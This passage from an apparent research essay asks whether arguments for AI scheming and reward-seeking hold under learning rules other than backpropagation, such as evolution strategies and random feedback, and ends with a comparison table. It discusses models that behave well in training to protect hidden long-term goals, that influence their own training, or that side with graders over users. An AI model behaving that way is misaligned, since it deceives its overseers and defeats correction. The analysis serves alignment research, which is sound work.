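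The post also suggests that evolution had a stronger reason than gradient descent to favour short descriptions, because a genome has to pass through a bottleneck. This pressure depends on how a method describes a network, not on whether it uses gradients. ES adjust every weight separately and have no such bottleneck. NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, starts with small networks and adds parts, so it comes closer to having one. A commenter on the post objects that short descriptions fill more of weight space, so even a search from random weights would tend to find them. This is the volume argument again, and it too applies to many rules.

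Schemers are at a disadvantage in speed because they have to work out on each input how to behave and whether it is safe to stop behaving well. Hubinger accepts this but doubts that developers can use it. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network's size increases. The peak lies near the smallest network that can fit the training data, so developers who choose the smallest network that works may get one that generalizes badly. Carlsmith thinks that the disadvantage of extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, though both effects may be small. A network's size limits its computation under any learning rule. Within that limit, how strongly training discourages wasted computation depends on how well it can detect small disadvantages.

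### Changing the nearest goal

Some arguments for scheming depend on the order in which a system learns things. In a simple version, a system happens to acquire a long-term goal, then learns enough about its own training to see that behaving well would protect that goal. Carlsmith also examines a version in which training creates the goal because it leads to higher reward:

1. When the system first understands that it is in training, its goal still earns less than the maximum reward.
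2. The system already knows enough to work out what would earn more.
3. Many long-term goals would give it a reason to use this knowledge, so at least one of them is probably close to its present goal.
4. Training makes the smallest change that brings the reward, and the system becomes a schemer.

In Hubinger's example, a system's goal changes from collecting gold coins in the current game to collecting them indefinitely. It then behaves well during training so that it can collect more coins afterward.

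Carlsmith points out that the intended goal may be just as close to the system's current goal as a scheming goal is. A system that wants round gold objects needs only a small change to want gold coins. If its goal is a messy set of habits focused on the current game, redirecting all of them towards the distant future could take more work than correcting a few. But there may be far more scheming goals than aligned ones nearby.

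The argument also needs a path along which every small step raises the reward. Let h be how far into the future the system's goal extends, and let u be how well it understands its own training. Suppose that a longer horizon changes the reward by

h·u − 0.1·h

The first term is the benefit of playing along with training, and the second is the penalty for being distracted by the future. The slope with respect to h is u − 0.1, so gradient descent shortens the horizon at u = 0.05 and lengthens it at u = 0.5. The outcome therefore depends on whether the system understands its training before or after its goal has settled.

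Sceptics and believers disagree about this order. Pretraining on text teaches a language model a lot about machine learning, which could make u high early on. But it also teaches the model what people mean by honesty or helpfulness, so later training might only have to connect those concepts to its behaviour.

The formula favors the argument by assuming that even a tiny increase in h brings some benefit. Extending a goal slightly further into the future may bring no benefit until the goal reaches past the end of training. The slope is then zero up to that threshold, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but not a decisive one, because a network with very many weights may offer a gradual route to such a goal.

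ES weaken the objection slightly, because their noisy copies can jump past the threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations of the noise away, about 2.3% of copies cross it. With 30 copies per update, that is roughly two copies in every three updates. At four standard deviations, about one copy crosses in a thousand updates. A genetic algorithm can take larger jumps and keeps each successful mutant whole, so a single mutation that removed the time limit could survive without any useful halfway stage. Predictive coding should pass through flat regions faster than gradient descent, but only if they are saddle points with a way down.

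With random feedback, the loss in the two-weight network with a feedback weight of −1 rose more than thirteenfold before it fell. A rule that can temporarily worsen performance may reach goals that gradient descent would not reach from the same start, and it may also miss the nearest goal. Guess-and-check doesn't follow a path, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Whether training removes costly hidden reasoning

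The main argument from gradient descent against scheming is that backpropagation computes how each weight affects the loss. If hidden reasoning makes the system even slightly worse at its task, the gradient for the responsible weights points towards removing it. A system that developed long-term goals early might therefore lose them, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously.

Even with accurate slopes, gradient descent pushes against the reasoning only if the reasoning makes the training objective worse. If the reasoning doesn't change the system's output in training, its slope is zero, unless an added penalty such as weight decay pushes against it. Hubinger relies on this point to argue that gradient descent stops changing a schemer's long-term goal once the schemer gets the best possible score, because the score then no longer depends on which goal it has.

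To see how ES would affect a hidden computation that slightly lowers accuracy, suppose that moving the weights a distance of 1 in some direction would remove the computation and raise accuracy by one percentage point.

1. With σ = 0.001, a typical copy moves 0.001 in that direction, which changes its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points.
2. If the copies' accuracies differ by about two points for other reasons, the useful signal is 1/2,000 of the noise.
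3. The push towards removal adds up with the number of updates T, and the random drift with its square root. With N copies, the ratio of push to drift is √(TN)/2,000.
4. With 30 copies, the two are equal after about 133,000 updates.

The fine-tuning runs described earlier lasted a few hundred updates, so ES would hardly change such a computation. Backpropagation also relies on a limited sample of answers, but random changes to billions of unrelated weights don't add to its noise. More copies would help ES but require proportionally more computation.

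Small flaws in a goal would also be harder for ES to correct. Xu notes that once a system's goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, further improvement brings very little reward. If the slope of the reward becomes 100 times smaller, gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps to make the same correction. ES need about 10,000 times as many updates for the correction to stand out from the drift, if the other differences between copies stay the same.

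However, the drift also makes a schemer's goals less secure. Under gradient descent, a goal that doesn't affect the score could stay fixed. Under ES, it would be part of the random walk, so the system might lose or replace its long-term goal even if selection favored neither change. The same drift could gradually remove goals that the developers wanted.

Random feedback can also miss such a computation. In the networks of Boeshertz and colleagues, only the upper layers aligned with the feedback, so reasoning that hurts performance could survive in the lower layers. Forward-forward learning might not detect the harm to performance at all, since an early layer's score doesn't depend on whether later layers use its output well. These weaknesses also make it harder to build elaborate reasoning across many layers, including the reasoning scheming needs.

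Some researchers also worry that an advanced system could influence its own training to keep its goals. This possibility doesn't depend on backpropagation, because any learning rule that updates a system based on its behaviour lets that behaviour affect how the system changes.

### The analogy with natural selection

Xu and others compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people use contraception and care about many other things. A system trained for one purpose might likewise end up pursuing a different one. Since evolution strategies and genetic algorithms borrow from evolution, one might expect the analogy to fit them better than it fits gradient descent.

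Evolution strategies (ES) differ from natural selection in one important respect. Like SGD, ES directly changes the weights of the network that acts. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns from its own rewards over a lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain would make more than a billion updates in 20 years, and selection would not correct any of them until the next generation. Critics of the analogy between natural selection and training argue that this arrangement explains much of the gap between reproductive success and what people want.

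Learned optimizers are a closer match to evolution and the brain, because they too have an outer and an inner loop. The rules Disco57 and Disco103 come closest, because their outer loop shapes the loss from which agents learn, somewhat as evolution shaped the brain's rewards. Unlike in evolution, though, researchers chose the score for the outer loop. A network that keeps learning by a local rule after deployment would match the brain in another way, since developers would have shaped its starting point but not its later experience.

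Selective breeding may be a better comparison for ordinary training. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and under what conditions, much as developers choose the data and the reward. The example of dogs is mildly reassuring, since breeding has made most of them friendly to people. But a friendly dog doesn't share all of its owner's values, and its friendliness is weak evidence of how it would behave with far greater abilities. ES and genetic algorithms closely resemble breeding, because they make random changes and favour the results that score well. Gradient descent makes more targeted changes, which supporters of the breeding comparison count as a further advantage.

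People also disagree about whether selection with tiny mutations and very many tries is mathematically the same as SGD. Critics say that the noise has a different form and that the step size (the factor multiplying the gradient) depends on the size of the gradient in the selection model but not in SGD. They also say that a population can split into separate groups at a saddle point, while SGD follows a single path. Defenders regard some of these differences as details that also vary between optimizers such as SGD and Adam. Even an exact equivalence would not settle what goals a trained network acquires, because the difference between genes and brains would remain.

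A more useful parallel may be the way traits change together. In biology, Lande's equation gives the short-term response to selection:

change in average traits = G × selection pressure

G is a table of how much the traits vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.5. Selecting only for the first, with a pressure of 1, raises it by 1 and the second by 0.5. In a network, the corresponding table measures how far two behaviours depend on the same weights. This shared dependence might help explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code changed unrelated behaviour, but that is so far a conjecture.

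ES and gradient descent should produce the same side effects on average when the noise is small, because the overlap between behaviours is a property of the network. Random feedback could produce different side effects, since it moves the weights in a different direction. Over longer periods, selection may also change the effects that mutations tend to have, so that useful mutations become more common, much as training changes which features a network can easily adjust. The strength of this effect in nature is disputed, because most mutations spread for their immediate benefits.

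### Reward-seeking in current models

Reward-seeking is easier to study than scheming. A reward-seeker does whatever it believes will get a high score, whether or not users want it, and doesn't need a long-term plan.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because pleasing the grader and helping the user usually require the same behaviour. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code and starts to use that style. It may be seeking reward, or it may assume that users prefer the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two explanations by fine-tuning the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer another, then observing whose preference it follows.

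They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model or on how long and varied its training was, or the smaller replication may have missed it.

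In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes the mechanism: rewarding a behaviour improves the model's skill at it and strengthens the motivation behind it, and both effects carry over to similar tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

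The argument that a trait spreads when it goes with a higher score doesn't depend on gradients. For ES, it follows directly from the update. Let t measure a trait, such as how often the model sides with the grader.

1. If the noise is small, the trait of copy i differs from the parent's by σ·(v·εᵢ), where v is the list of slopes of t with respect to the weights.
2. The parent's weights change by (α/N)·Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ, so its trait changes by (α/N)·Σᵢ Zᵢ(v·εᵢ).
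3. Substituting the first line into the second gives

change in trait = (α/σ) × average of Zᵢ(tᵢ − t)

The scores Zᵢ average zero, so the last factor is the covariance between score and trait across the copies. The trait spreads if copies that have more of it tend to score higher. The score doesn't have to be differentiable. A similar formula holds for gradient-based reinforcement learning in the ideal case where training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score. In practice, all the answers depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one also affects others.

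The formula also shows how a trait can change without increasing reward. With 30 copies, chance alone produces some covariance between the trait and the score at every update. If α is half of σ, a trait unrelated to the score drifts over 100 updates by about 0.9 times its typical spread between copies. Averaging over 3,000 copies would reduce this to 0.09. With noise as large as researchers use on language models, the first step is only a rough approximation.

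The argument about variety also carries over. If the score is an average over k environments, strengthening a habit that works in only one of them improves 1/k of the average, while strengthening a strategy that works everywhere improves all of it. With ten environments, training pushes ten times as hard toward the general strategy, whether it uses a gradient or the scores of noisy copies. If the general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely, and each unit of training multiplies its odds against the habit by e^(1 − 1/k), it catches up after 13.8 units with two environments, after 7.7 with ten, and never with one. If each layer learns from a separate score, there is no common reward to seek, so the argument would not apply in this form.

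Both o3 and Olmo 3 learned through backpropagation, so neither result shows what ES would do. The closest evidence described earlier is the conciseness task of Qiu and colleagues, in which ES avoided a hack that some GRPO runs found, but that task measured the models' behaviour, not their goals. Researchers could train the same model with ES and with GRPO on the same varied tasks, stop both at the same score, and give both the test with conflicting beliefs. They would need several seeds per method because of the drift. The documents would also have to produce equally strong beliefs in both models, since the test can't show which side a model favours if the model doesn't believe the documents.

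### The arguments compared

The entries below follow from how each rule works. Few of them rest on direct measurements of goals.

| Argument | What it assumes about training | Backpropagation and predictive coding | Random feedback | Evolution strategies | Separate objectives for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong goal can fit all the training data | Selection for behaviour | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies to each layer's score, but not to unsupervised Hebbian layers |
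| More goals lead to scheming than to honesty | A prior over functions that training roughly respects | Plausible, but the prior for goals is unknown | Uncertain, since the feedback also selects solutions | Plausible, with the same unknown prior | Needs a new count |
| Schemers can have simpler goals | A prior that favours short descriptions | Plausible, though the saving may be tiny | Uncertain | Plausible, though the saving may be tiny | Needs a new analysis |
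| Schemers waste computation | A limit on computation, or a detectable cost | Applies | The limit applies, but small costs are harder to detect | The limit applies, but noise hides small costs | The limit applies, but a layer may not detect costs elsewhere |
| Training turns the nearest goal into a scheming one | Small steps that each raise the score | Applies if a gradual path exists | Weaker, because steps can lower the score | Applies on average, with small jumps and drift | Weaker, because layers don't follow one score |
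| Training removes costly hidden reasoning | Accurate credit for each weight | Strongest here, if the reasoning has a cost | Weak in layers that align poorly | Weak unless there are very many copies | Weak for reasoning spread over several layers |
| Varied training favours reward-seeking | One score averaged over many environments | Applies | Applies, with less accurate updates | Applies, with more drift | Doesn't apply without a shared reward |
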